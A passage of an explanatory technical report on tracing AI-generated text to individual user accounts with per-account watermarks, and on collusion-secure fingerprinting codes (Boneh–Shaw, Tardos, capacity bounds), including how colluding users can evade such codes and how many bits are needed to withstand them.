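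For example, if a coin lands heads 10% of the time, $h$ is 0.325 nats and $r_2$ is 0.198. With $2^{32}$ users (about 4.3 billion), the expected number of false fits falls below one at about 112 tosses, but 68 are enough to identify the user, plus about 9 more to keep the error within 5%. The expected number overstates the tosses needed because a few unusually predictable texts, such as an unbroken run of tails, fit a huge number of keys and account for most of the average. The threshold tracer sets those texts aside, and few innocent keys fit the rest.

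Li and colleagues measured $h/r_2$ at 1.61 on GPT-2, 1.60 on Pythia-410M and 1.57 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the billion-account example, the count gives a requirement of about 15 tokens of GPT-2 text, although 9 are enough. But the threshold is essential at short lengths. In simulations without it, the false accusation rate exceeded the target by one to four orders of magnitude.

### How much entropy do chat models leave?

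GPT-2 is a poor guide to current chatbots because it is small and was not trained as an assistant. Assistant training makes answers more uniform. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the entropy of one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, at three stages. It was 1.175 nats per token before assistant training, 1.055 after training on example answers, and 0.776 after further training on human preferences, which produced the chat model Zephyr. These figures include only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so they leave out some entropy.

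*LLM Probability Concentration* reports the effect in Llama models as a branching factor, the number of equally likely words that would give the same entropy. Assistant training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, it could drop from 12 to 1.2, or from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.18.

With a one-in-a-million chance of error, the formula gives these minimum lengths:

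| Model | Entropy (nats per token) | Tokens to detect | Tokens to name one of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.34 | 6 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B, before assistant training | 1.175 | 12 | 29 |
| Zephyr | 0.776 | 18 | 45 |
| Hypothetical low-entropy text | 0.1 | 138 | 345 |

The detection column applies the same rule with a single key. None of these is a current commercial model, so the right row for Claude or ChatGPT is uncertain. The right row also depends on the task. *WaterMod* (2025) found consistently lower entropy in code and mathematics than in ordinary prose. A short program might therefore contain too little information to name its user, even if the provider can detect its mark.

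The amount of text needed also depends on the prompt. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) reports separate results for the 20% of prompts that left the least entropy in the model's output. On these, a watermark detector alone reached 75% accuracy, and adding a classifier trained to recognise the model's style raised this to over 95%. The classifier doesn't help trace a user, because the model's style is the same for all users.

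### False alarms from many keys

Giving every account its own key can also make detection worse. If the accounts have no mark in common, the provider must try every key to test whether a text is machine-made, and each key adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* that if each key has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.8% with two keys and 80.6% with 32. With a billion keys, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million per key would match a human-written text to about 1,000 accounts.

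The provider can correct for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of keys. To keep the overall chance of an error at one in a million with a billion keys, the test for each key can have an error rate of at most one in $10^{15}$. This stricter limit adds $\log N$ nats to the evidence required, the same $\log N$ as in the tracing formula.

With the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and half the vocabulary green, a 200-token output would need about 156 green tokens to reach this limit. With one shared key and their usual threshold, 129 were enough. Their watermarked outputs averaged 159.5 green tokens, so a typical output would pass only narrowly and many would fail.

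Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, tested how the number of keys affects detection on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Their baseline detector tried every key and compared the highest score with a threshold. As the number of keys rose from 20 to 2,000, the share of unmarked texts it flagged rose from 17.8% to 29.5%. They reset the threshold for each number of keys to maximize accuracy, so the rise in false positives reflects only part of the damage. The share of texts classified fully correctly, including the user, also fell from 82% to 72%. These false-positive rates are far too high to support accusations, but they rise with the number of keys, as the theory predicts.

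Their remedy is to use two marks. A hash of the preceding words assigns each token either to a mark that all users share or to the user's own mark. The provider tests for the shared mark first, with one key, so the number of users no longer affects detection. With 1,000 user keys, this cut the false-positive rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. But the user's mark now gets only some of the tokens. If it gets half and the entropy is spread evenly, tracing requires twice as much text. The share of fully correct results fell from 75.4% to 71.5%.

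Trying a billion keys is also slow. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by hiding the account number bit by bit, with two keys for each bit, so a billion accounts need only 60 keys.

The correction reduces a test's power especially sharply when a tracer wants to label single tokens, for instance in a document that several accounts helped to write. In an example by Zhou and colleagues with 32 candidate keys, a corrected test on one token has only 3.4% of the power it would have if the tracer already knew the right key. They recover some of the lost power by using neighbouring tokens, which usually come from the same account.

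The correction also assumes that human text is 50% green on average under every key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that a key may happen to mark more of the common word sequences green, so that human text is, say, 50.5% green. This hardly matters in a 200-token passage. In 10,000 tokens it shifts the score by a full standard deviation, which raises the false alarm rate from one in $10^{15}$ to about one in $5 \times 10^{11}$. The user with that key would face 2,000 times the intended risk. The researchers tried 50 keys for each setting and kept the best. A provider with a billion users would have to screen a billion keys, or leave some users at greater risk than others.

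### What the tracer needs to know

In the $(\log N)/h$ result, the tracer knows the model's probabilities for the text. This is rare in practice because it usually requires knowing the prompt. A provider that had kept the prompt would probably have kept the response too, and could search its log for the text instead.

The text must also be unedited. If the user changes one word, the right key no longer produces the text exactly, and the tracer will almost certainly name nobody. Naming nobody protects innocent users but makes evasion trivial. A usable tracer has to accept keys that approximately reproduce the text, and then the proof no longer applies. Li and colleagues leave open whether tracing edited text can still take only $(\log N)/h$ tokens or must take the larger $(\log N)/r_2$. Neither figure includes the extra tokens needed to trace a coalition.

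## Why can no fingerprint trace colluding users with certainty?

Shaw and Boneh set out the standard model of collusion in a 1995 cryptography conference paper and a 1998 journal paper. The distributor gives each user a codeword of $L$ bits and hides it in that user's copy. Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* describes how the distributor can do this for a film by cutting it into $L$ short segments and making two nearly identical versions of each. A user whose codeword begins 101 gets version 1 of the first segment, version 0 of the second and version 1 of the third.

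A coalition compares its members' copies. Where the copies differ, the members know they have found a hidden bit, and they can use either version. Where all the copies agree, they have only one version and no sign that it carries a bit. The marking assumption is the premise that a coalition cannot change a hidden bit on which all its copies agree. The feasible set of a coalition $C$ contains every codeword it can produce under this assumption:

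$$F(C) = \{\, y \in \{0,1\}^L : \text{at every position } i,\ y_i = x_i \text{ for some codeword } x \text{ in } C \,\}.$$

Some papers call this set the "envelope" or "descendant set", according to *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes* (2024).

When a copy leaks, the distributor reads its codeword and runs a tracing algorithm that returns a list of accused users. Tracing succeeds if the list includes at least one member of the coalition and nobody outside it.

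A coalition might also blur a segment to make its bit unreadable. Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003) show in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes* that this doesn't help the coalition where its copies differ, because the tracer can read each unreadable bit as a 0, which the coalition could have written there anyway.

### A six-bit example

Suppose Alice's codeword is 101100 and Bob's is 100111. They agree on bits 1, 2 and 4, so together they can produce any codeword of the form 10?1??, where each ? can be 0 or 1. Six of these eight codewords are neither Alice's nor Bob's. If an innocent user holds one of the six, Alice and Bob can publish that user's exact codeword.

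Larger coalitions can change more bits. If the distributor chooses every bit by tossing a fair coin, $c$ users agree on a given bit with probability $2^{1-c}$. On average, two users agree on half the bits and ten agree on one in 512. With 1,000-bit codewords, those ten could change all but about two bits.

### The majority attack

Now add a third user, Carol, and take a majority vote on each bit:

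| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of Alice, Bob and Carol can produce the majority codeword of all three. Where Alice's and Bob's bits agree, their shared bit is the majority. Where their bits differ, they can choose either value, including the majority one. The same is true of the other two pairs.

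Suppose a copy with the codeword 101101 appears online, and any two of Alice, Bob and Carol could have made it. Whichever one the tracer accuses, the culprits could be the other two. If it accuses nobody, a guilty pair escapes. The same argument works for any three codewords of any length, so no binary code with three or more users can trace two colluders without some risk of error.

Using more than two versions of each segment can help the distributor trace colluders. Suppose three users each have a different version of a single segment. If two of them collude and can publish only a version that one of them holds, the distributor can identify its holder with certainty. Blayer and Tassa cite a theorem that certainty requires more versions than colluders. But if colluders can also blur the segment, every pair can produce the same unreadable result, and the distributor again can't accuse anyone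 without risking a false accusation.

### Random codes and secret keys

If the colluders know everyone's codewords, the tracer will fail at least a third of the time against at least one pair. Given the majority codeword, its best option is to accuse one of the three users, but each user belongs to only two of the three pairs.

Barg and colleagues extended the attack to $c$ colluders, who output the majority value at each position among their own codewords and those of $c-1$ other users. Any $c$ of these $2c-1$ users could have produced the result, so the error rate against some coalition is at least $(c-1)/(2c-1)$. This bound is 40% for three colluders and approaches 50% as the coalition grows.

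Keeping codewords secret can make the attack much less likely to succeed. Where Alice's and Bob's bits differ, the majority bit is Carol's. If they don't know her codeword, they have to guess three bits, with a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right. If they differed on 100 bits and Carol's codeword were random, the chance would be 1 in $2^{100}$.

The distributor must therefore choose the code at random and keep the choice secret. *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* (Anthapadmanabhan, Barg and Dumer) follows the usual practice in cryptography: users may know how the distributor generates codes, but not the key that selects one. The distributor also needs enough keys, because colluders facing $K$ equally likely codes can guess the right one with probability $1/K$ and then use the majority attack, so the error rate is at least $1/(3K)$. An error rate of one in a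 million requires at least 333,334 possible codes, or a 19-bit key.

The tracer can err by accusing an innocent user or by missing every colluder. Blayer and Tassa argue that the distributor should tolerate far more misses than false accusations, because people who leak content tend to do it again. In their example with a million users, the chance of accusing any innocent user is at most 1 in 1,000, but the chance of missing all the colluders may be as high as 75%. If the errors are independent, the distributor needs at most four leaks on average to catch a colluder.

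### The staircase code

Shaw and Boneh also constructed a code with a small error rate. For four users, it has three blocks of $d$ bits each:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| User 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| User 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| User 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

Before hiding the bits, the distributor shuffles the $3d$ positions into a secret order, the same for every user.

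The shuffle hides the boundaries between blocks. Only user 2 has different bits in blocks 1 and 2, so a coalition without user 2 cannot tell those blocks apart. Similarly, a coalition without user 3 cannot tell block 2 from block 3. One version of the tracing procedure works as follows:

1. Undo the shuffle and count the 1s in each block. Call the counts $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$.
2. If $k_1 > 0$, accuse user 1. Everyone else has only 0s in block 1, so no coalition without user 1 could have put a 1 there.
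3. If $k_3 < d$, accuse user 4. Everyone else has only 1s in block 3.
4. If $k_2$ exceeds $k_1$ by at least $d/2$, accuse user 2.
5. If $k_3$ exceeds $k_2$ by at least $d/2$, accuse user 3.

The tracer always accuses someone. If it accuses nobody in steps 2 and 3, then $k_1 = 0$ and $k_3 = d$. The count therefore rises by $d$ from block 1 to block 3, so it rises by at least $d/2$ either from block 1 to block 2 or from block 2 to block 3.

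Suppose $d = 100$ and users 2 and 4 collude. Their codewords both have 0s in block 1 and differ throughout blocks 2 and 3. To protect user 4, they must fill block 3 with 1s. Since they cannot tell it from block 2, they have to fill both, which produces user 2's codeword. If they choose bits at random instead, the counts of 1s will be 0, about 50 and about 50, and step 3 will identify user 4.

Under the marking assumption, the accusations in steps 2 and 3 are certain to be correct, but those in steps 4 and 5 carry a small risk of implicating an innocent user. Suppose users 1, 3 and 4 collude and user 2 is innocent. If they write 100 1s among the 200 positions of blocks 1 and 2, the secret shuffle will put about 50 in each block. To implicate user 2, at least 75 would have to land in block 2. The probability of this is about 7 in 10 trillion, and no other number of 1s would improve the colluders'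 chances.

The majority proof still applies to this code. The majority of the first three codewords is user 2's codeword, so users 1 and 3 could frame user 2 by producing it exactly. But they would have to guess which 100 of the 200 positions belong to block 2, and their chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in $10^{59}$. If each block had only one bit, they would succeed half the time.

Peikert, shelat and Smith apply the same idea to larger groups in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*. Among $c+1$ users, there are $c+1$ coalitions of size $c$, each omitting a different user, so no user belongs to all of them. If the code is so short that each coalition has a good chance of producing the same codewords, the tracer cannot safely accuse anyone.

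The staircase needs another block for every additional user, so it is impractical for a large service. Later designs, such as the Tardos codes of 2003, use shorter codewords.

### Weaker guarantees

Some codes give up part of the tracing goal in return for certainty. Rochanakul (2011), in *Two-Level Fingerprinting Codes*, defines four properties, each of which implies those above it in this table:

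| Property | Guarantee against coalitions of up to $c$ users | Possible with bits and no error? |
|---|---|---|
| Frameproof | No coalition can produce an outsider's codeword | Yes |
| Secure frameproof | Two coalitions with no member in common cannot produce the same codeword | Yes |
| Identifiable parent | All coalitions that could have produced a codeword share at least one member | No |
| Traceability | The user whose codeword is closest to the leaked one is always guilty | No |

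The last column applies to two or more colluders among at least three users. The majority attack rules out identifiable parents, and therefore traceability.

A simple frameproof code for four users is 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. A coalition without user 3 has only 0s in the third position, so it cannot produce user 3's codeword. If the distributor accuses only a user whose codeword exactly matches the leaked one, it will never accuse an innocent user. But any two users can produce 0000, which matches nobody, so colluders can escape accusation.

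The codewords 000, 011, 101 and 110 form a secure frameproof code against two colluders. Taking the majority bit at each position of the first three codewords gives 001. Any pair of those three users can produce 001, but no pair that includes user 4 can. A distributor who finds 001 can therefore clear user 4 and knows that two of the other three users are guilty, but cannot tell which two.

Codes of this general kind are older than digital fingerprinting. *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes* (2012) traces them to Rényi's work on "separating systems" in the 1960s.

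### Catching more than one colluder

Even a good code can guarantee only one correct accusation. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the colluders can publish one member's copy unchanged. Nothing in that copy depends on the other members, so it contains no evidence against them. The same applies to three people who pool chatbot answers but publish a passage from only one account.

The tracer can sometimes do better if the colluders blend their copies. Barg and colleagues constructed codes for two colluders that let the tracer identify either one of them with certainty or both with a very small chance of error. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) reports image tests that reliably detected every member of coalitions of up to 20 users who had averaged or otherwise combined their copies.

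*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) shows that tracing over repeated leaks can overcome the limit of identifying only one guilty user. A provider could close each account it traces and wait for the next leak. If it catches at least one new colluder each time, a group of five will run out of accounts after at most five leaks.

The coalition may also be larger than the distributor planned for. Rochanakul describes two-level codes, which let the distributor identify a guilty user's group when the coalition is too large to identify an individual. For an AI provider, the group might be a company with many accounts, and knowing which company it is could be enough to start an investigation.

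### When the marking assumption fails

The marking assumption suits software fairly well. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues explain that the distributor hides the fingerprint among the program's own bits, so users who change bits at random risk breaking the program. AI outputs, especially text, can be changed much more without being spoiled. Colluders can violate the assumption if they have a source of unmarked content, can locate the marks, or can destroy bits without spoiling the content.

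Colluders with unmarked content can replace any passage, even one where all their marks agree. They can write that content themselves or use a model that doesn't mark its output, although *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. This matters most for the staircase code's "certain" accusations. Suppose users 2, 3 and 4 replace a tenth of the content, and the detector reads unmarked content as random bits. Block 1 should contain only 0s, but about five of its 100 bits will be 1s, so Step 2 will accuse user 1, who is innocent.

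A detector that reports unmarked passages as unreadable avoids this error but still loses the bits. The tracer could also ignore a few inconsistent bits. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) constructs codes that still work when colluders violate the marking assumption at a limited fraction of positions. Someone who takes most of a document from an unmarked source could exceed that limit.

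If users can locate the marks, they can alter shared bits without comparing copies. Li and colleagues contrast two AI watermarks on this point. Tree-Ring places a ring pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts, and someone who can reverse the generation process can locate the ring. A green-list watermark has no particular words to remove, because the evidence lies in the statistics of the whole passage. The location of the marks is therefore easier to hide in text, although a user can still rewrite everything.

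Predictable patterns in data can also reveal marks. *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data* (2020) considers recipients who attack a dataset's fingerprint by using correlations in the data or by flipping bits. The marking assumption covers neither attack, so the researchers could not use Boneh–Shaw tracing directly and used the code only to decide which parts of a fingerprint different recipients should share. Similar problems could arise in AI-generated tables or source code if a marked entry looks inconsistent with those around it.

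The most common problem for AI text is editing that destroys bits, since a user can cut or reword a passage and still have a useful document. When colluders erase a bit that all their copies share, they remove evidence that the marking assumption would have preserved. According to *The Blob* (2020), if colluders can erase a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the bits they share, the codewords in a Tardos code must be $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ times as long. Erasing half the shared bits therefore requires a code four times as long, and erasing 90% requires one 100 times as long. Flipped bits are more dangerous than erased ones because the tracer does not know which bits to ignore.

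Blending copies can also change shared bits by accident. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of recordings whose codewords differed in only one bit, mixing each pair in varying proportions and decoding the results. With the watermarking system AudioSeal, the output matched one of the two original codewords in 299 of 300 trials. With VoiceMark, near-equal mixtures often gave a codeword that matched neither, so at least one shared bit must have changed. Fingerprinting theory may therefore apply to AudioSeal, but applying it to VoiceMark requires allowing for such errors.

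When Liu and colleagues averaged two ordinary copies, tracing failed in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials across five systems. They treated every possible codeword as a separate user and did not use a collusion-resistant code. Adding such a code would be difficult because these systems carry only 10 or 16 bits. A staircase code for four users would fit into 16 bits with five bits per block. But colluders could then frame user 2, who is innocent, with a probability of about 10%, even if every bit their copies had in common survived.

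## How long must a fingerprint be to withstand a given number of colluders?

In the staircase code, both the number of blocks and the size of each block grow with the number of users. Boneh and Shaw proved the code secure for $c+1$ users and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ when each of its $c$ blocks has $2c^2\log(2c/\varepsilon)$ bits, according to Peikert and colleagues. At that length, a codeword for a billion users and an error rate of one in a thousand would have more than $10^{28}$ bits. Boneh and Shaw also built a code for large services. Its length grows only slowly with the number of users but with the fourth power of the coalition size. The mathematician Gábor Tardos then cut that length to roughly its square root in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003).

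### Tardos's code

The distributor first chooses $c$, the largest coalition the code should withstand, and $\varepsilon$, the acceptable chance of accusing any particular innocent user. With Tardos's original constants, which Blayer and Tassa list, the procedure is:

1. Let $k$ be $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up. Make each codeword $L = 100c^2k$ bits long.
2. For each position $i$, draw a secret bias $p_i$ between $t$ and $1-t$, where $t = 1/(300c)$.
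3. Give each user a 1 at position $i$ with probability $p_i$ and a 0 otherwise, independently of all other users.
4. When a copy leaks, find the positions where its codeword has a 1. At each one, add $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$ to the score of every user who also has a 1 there, and subtract $\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)}$ from the score of every user who has a 0.
5. Accuse every user whose total score exceeds $Z = 20ck$.

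The biases in step 2 have the density

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{(\pi - 4t')\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad t' = \arcsin\sqrt{t}.$$

This is the arcsine distribution with its extreme ends cut off. The distributor can draw from it by picking a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees and squaring its sine. Biases near 0 and 1 are the most likely, and about two fifths are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

At strongly biased positions, even the members of a large group often all share the same bit, and under the marking assumption they can't change it. Ten colluders agree at about a third of the positions in this code, compared with one in 512 if the distributor tosses fair coins.

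The score gives more weight to rare matches. If the leaked copy has a 1 at a position with a bias of 10%, a user who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and a user with a 0 loses a third of a point. At a bias of 90%, a user with a 1 gains a third of a point, and a user with a 0 loses 3 points.

Suppose a provider has a billion accounts and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone falsely. The error allowed per user is then one in $10^{12}$, so $k = 28$. The code needs 11,200 bits to withstand two colluders, 280,000 for ten and 28 million for a hundred.

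### Why innocent users score near zero

The colluders don't know an innocent user's bits, so the codeword they leak is independent of those bits. At each position that counts, the user's score rises by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ with probability $p$ and falls by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ with probability $1-p$. This change has mean zero and variance 1, whatever the bias $p$. The score over the whole code therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{L}$. In the code for ten colluders, the standard deviation is at most 529 points, and the threshold is 5,600.

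If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of about seven standard deviations would be enough for an error of one in $10^{12}$. Tardos's proof avoids this assumption, since a single position in the ten-colluder code can add as many as 55 points. It bounds the average of $e^{\alpha S}$ instead, where $S$ is the innocent user's score and $\alpha = 1/(10c)$:

1. Each position multiplies the average of $e^{\alpha S}$ by at most $1 + \alpha^2$, which is less than $e^{\alpha^2}$.
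2. Over $L$ positions, the average is therefore at most $e^{\alpha^2 L} = e^k$.
3. A score above $Z$ would make $e^{\alpha S}$ larger than $e^{\alpha Z} = e^{2k}$.
4. A positive quantity with an average of at most $e^k$ can exceed $e^{2k}$ with probability at most $e^{-k}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Why the colluders' total must grow

Suppose $z$ of the $c$ colluders have a 1 at a position with bias $p$. If they write a 0 there, nobody's score changes. If they write a 1, their combined score changes by

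$$\frac{z - cp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The colluders would like to write a 1 only where it lowers their total score, but they don't know the bias $p$. For example, if eight of ten colluders have a 1, writing it adds 6 points to their total when $p$ is 50% and subtracts 3.3 when $p$ is 90%.

With the arcsine density, the change averages to zero over all the biases that could have given eight 1s out of ten, apart from a small effect of the cut-off $t$. If $p = \sin^2\theta$, the average is proportional to the integral of the derivative of $\sin^{2z}\theta\,\cos^{2(c-z)}\theta$ from 0 to 90 degrees. When at least one colluder has a 1 and at least one has a 0, this product is zero at both ends, so the integral is zero. The colluders therefore cannot lower their total, on average, by anything they do at positions where their bits differ.

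In the remaining positions, the colluders all have the same bit and must write it. The total stays the same if that bit is 0, but every member gains points if it is 1. Averaged over the whole code, this adds $1/\pi$, or about 0.32 points, per position.

Over 280,000 positions, ten colluders collect about 90,000 points in total, or 9,000 each on average. At least one of them must score at least the average, which is well above the threshold of 5,600. The colluders can shift points among themselves, for instance by copying mostly from one member, but this makes that member easier to catch.

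The total can fall short by chance, but for $c$ of at least 4, Blayer and Tassa put the probability of missing every member of a coalition of up to $c$ below $\varepsilon^{c/4}$. For ten colluders in the billion-account example, that bound is one in $10^{30}$. For two colluders, a weaker bound gives about 6 in 100,000.

### Why the length grows with the square of the coalition

The colluders' combined score is about $L/\pi$, so each scores about $L/(\pi c)$ on average, while an innocent user's score varies by about $\sqrt{L}$. For the colluders to stand out, $L/c$ must be several times larger than $\sqrt{L}$, so $L$ must grow in proportion to $c^2$. This argument applies only to Tardos's way of scoring, and a better code might conceivably avoid this quadratic growth.

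Peikert and colleagues showed that no code can, at least at very low error rates. They considered any $c+1$ users and the $c+1$ coalitions that leave out one of them. At each position, the coalition counts its 1s and tosses a biased coin to decide what to write. For ten colluders, the probability of writing a 1 rises with the count as follows:

| 1s held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
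|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing a 1 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The first and last entries satisfy the marking assumption. Swapping one member for the user who was left out changes the count by at most one, so the two coalitions toss coins from the same or neighbouring columns. To tell the coalitions apart, the tracer has to distinguish a coin with probability $r$ from one with probability $r + d$, which takes on the order of $r(1-r)/d^2$ tosses. The table uses smaller steps near the ends, where small differences are easier to detect, so the number of tosses needed is proportional to $c^2$ in every column.

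In a shorter code, all $c+1$ coalitions could easily produce the same codewords, so the tracer couldn't safely accuse anyone. Peikert and colleagues concluded that a secure code needs on the order of $c^2\log(1/(c\varepsilon))$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is now the overall error rate.

Their proof requires $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to be larger than a constant times $m\log c$, where $m$ is the number of different bit patterns the $c+1$ users have across the code's positions. For $c = 10$, the eleven users can have up to 2,048 patterns, and $2{,}048 \times \ln 10$ is about 4,700. An overall error rate of one in a thousand gives $\ln(1/\varepsilon) \approx 7$, so the proof may not apply to codes that anyone would use. The journal version of *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (Tardos, 2008) proves a more general lower bound that covers reasonable error rates. Tardos's code is therefore as short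 as possible up to a constant factor.

Fingerprint length depends much more on coalition size than on the number of users. At the same overall error rate, going from ten thousand users to a billion makes a Tardos code about 70% longer, while going from two colluders to ten makes it 25 times as long.

### Reducing the constant

Tardos chose the constant 100 to make his proof convenient. Blayer and Tassa turned his other fixed numbers into variables and optimised them, which lowered the constant to 85 under comparable conditions, and further if the distributor tolerates more misses. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues also allowed more misses, which cut the length by more than half in typical cases. Assuming the scores follow bell curves halved it again, to about a fifth of Tardos's original length.

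A larger reduction in length came from scoring the 0s in the leaked codeword, which Tardos's score ignores. In the symmetric version, wherever the leaked copy has a 0, users who also have a 0 gain points and users with a 1 lose them. This doubles the growth of the colluders' total score to $2/\pi$ per position. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that with this score a constant of 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more. Their proof keeps the chance of missing every colluder as low as the chance of accusing a given innocent user, which is stricter than most distributors would need.

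For large coalitions, the constant can be reduced to $\pi^2/2$, or about 4.93. A rough calculation gives the same number. An innocent user's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L}$, so it exceeds $\sqrt{2Lk}$ with probability at most about $e^{-k}$. A colluder's score averages $2L/(\pi c)$. Setting this average equal to $\sqrt{2Lk}$ gives $L = (\pi^2/2)c^2k$. The constant approaches 4.93 slowly, because the excess shrinks as $c^{-1/3}$, a factor that is still 0.22 at a hundred colluders.

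Shorter codes may work in practice. Blayer and Tassa simulated Tardos's original scoring with 5 to 20 colluders and found that a constant below 8 was usually enough. With 20 colluders and error rates of 1%, their proof required a constant of about 38, while 6.4 worked in the simulation. Of the four attacks they tried, the most effective was writing a 1 wherever the colluders had a choice. But their simulations had only 100 users and allowed false accusation rates of 0.5% to 2%. They provide little evidence about an error rate of one in $10^{12}$ per user, which depends on events far too rare to appear in such a simulation.

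### The capacity limit

Information theory shows how much further the constant could fall. The capacity of a fingerprinting system is the largest number of bits about a user's identity that each hidden bit can carry while the error rate falls to zero as codewords get longer. *Saddle-point Solution of the Fingerprinting Capacity Game Under the Marking Assumption* (Huang and Moulin, 2009) calculates this capacity as the value of a game. The distributor picks a distribution of biases to maximize how informative the leaked codeword is, and the colluders pick a strategy to minimize it.

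With two colluders, the distributor's best strategy is to set each codeword bit by a fair coin toss, and the colluders' best strategy is to toss a fair coin wherever their bits differ, which is half the time. The other half of the leaked bits match both colluders, so each leaked bit carries half a bit of information about the pair on average. Dividing by the number of colluders gives a capacity of a quarter of a bit. Identifying one of a billion users takes about 30 bits of information, so the codewords must be about 120 bits long.

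In *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), Huang and Moulin proved their conjecture that the capacity for larger coalitions approaches $1/(2c^2\ln 2)$ bits per position, so a fingerprint for $N$ users must be about $2c^2\ln N$ positions long. Their proof assumes that the colluders' chance of writing a 1 varies smoothly with the share of 1s they hold, which excludes a majority vote. They consider this a mild restriction, and separate arguments for the upper and lower limits avoid it.

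The solution also gives each side's best strategy when the coalition is large. The distributor does best with the arcsine distribution that Tardos had already chosen. The colluders do best with the interleaving attack, in which they copy each bit from a randomly chosen member. They therefore don't need a sophisticated method to do nearly as well as possible.

Keeping the biases secret is essential. If ten colluders knew them, the capacity would be about 37 times lower, and it would fall by more than half with each additional colluder.

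The following lengths are for a billion accounts. The two Tardos columns allow a one-in-a-thousand chance of any false accusation:

| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Laarhoven and de Weger's constant of 23.79 | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,200 bits | 2,600 bits | 120 bits |
| 10 | 280,000 bits | 66,000 bits | 4,100 bits |
| 100 | 28 million bits | 6.6 million bits | 414,000 bits |

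The lengths in the capacity column don't account for a specific error rate, so a real code would need to be longer. A two-hour film with one hidden bit per second has 7,200 bits, which is enough to withstand four colluders with ten thousand recipients and the constant of 23.79.

Getting close to capacity can also require far more computation. Tardos's tracer is a "simple" decoder, which scores one user at a time. A "joint" decoder scores groups of users, which is more accurate, but a billion users can form about $10^{83}$ groups of ten. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) derives explicit scoring rules of both kinds that reach capacity in many of the cases studied. Laarhoven describes simple decoders as fast but suboptimal and joint decoders as slow but optimal.

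These capacities are for catching one colluder. The capacity for catching all of them is zero, because some colluders may contribute nothing to the leaked copy. According to *On the Saddle-point Solution*, the two capacities are the same if every colluder contributes equally, so a group that shares the risk fairly exposes all its members.

### When the coalition is larger than planned

The distributor must choose $c$ without knowing how many people will collude. In Tardos's code, choosing $c$ too low does not weaken the protection for innocent users, because the proof that their scores stay low does not depend on the size of the coalition. Blayer and Tassa's version of the theorem covers coalitions of any size.

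The distributor loses the ability to catch the colluders because more people share their total score, which still grows by about 0.32 points per position. In the code designed for ten colluders, the average score stays above the threshold of 5,600 for groups of up to about 16. A larger group that divides the points evenly will probably escape.

A distributor who then lowered the threshold or accused whoever had the highest score could accuse innocent people. Huang and Moulin suggest that in such cases the tracer could give the authorities a list of the more probable suspects to investigate further, but the list could be badly misleading. If a hundred people colluded against the ten-colluder code and wrote 1s wherever they could, they would score about 850 points each on average. The highest score among a billion innocent users would be around 3,000, so the top of the list would probably consist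 of innocent people.

Planning for a larger coalition is the safer choice, but doubling $c$ makes the code four times as long.

### Erased and flipped bits

Robust codes tolerate edits that destroy bits on which all the colluders agree. Cohen and colleagues define these codes with an erasure bound $\delta$. The colluders produce any codeword in their feasible set, then erase any of its bits, up to a fraction $\delta$ of the total. The code must still identify one of the colluders.

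In a Tardos code, erasing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the shared bits reduces the colluders' guaranteed points by the same fraction. The length needed to distinguish them from innocent users grows with the inverse square of those points, which explains the factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ in *The Blob*.

Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery published a code in 2010 that tolerates any fraction $\delta$ below 1. Cohen and colleagues give its length as on the order of

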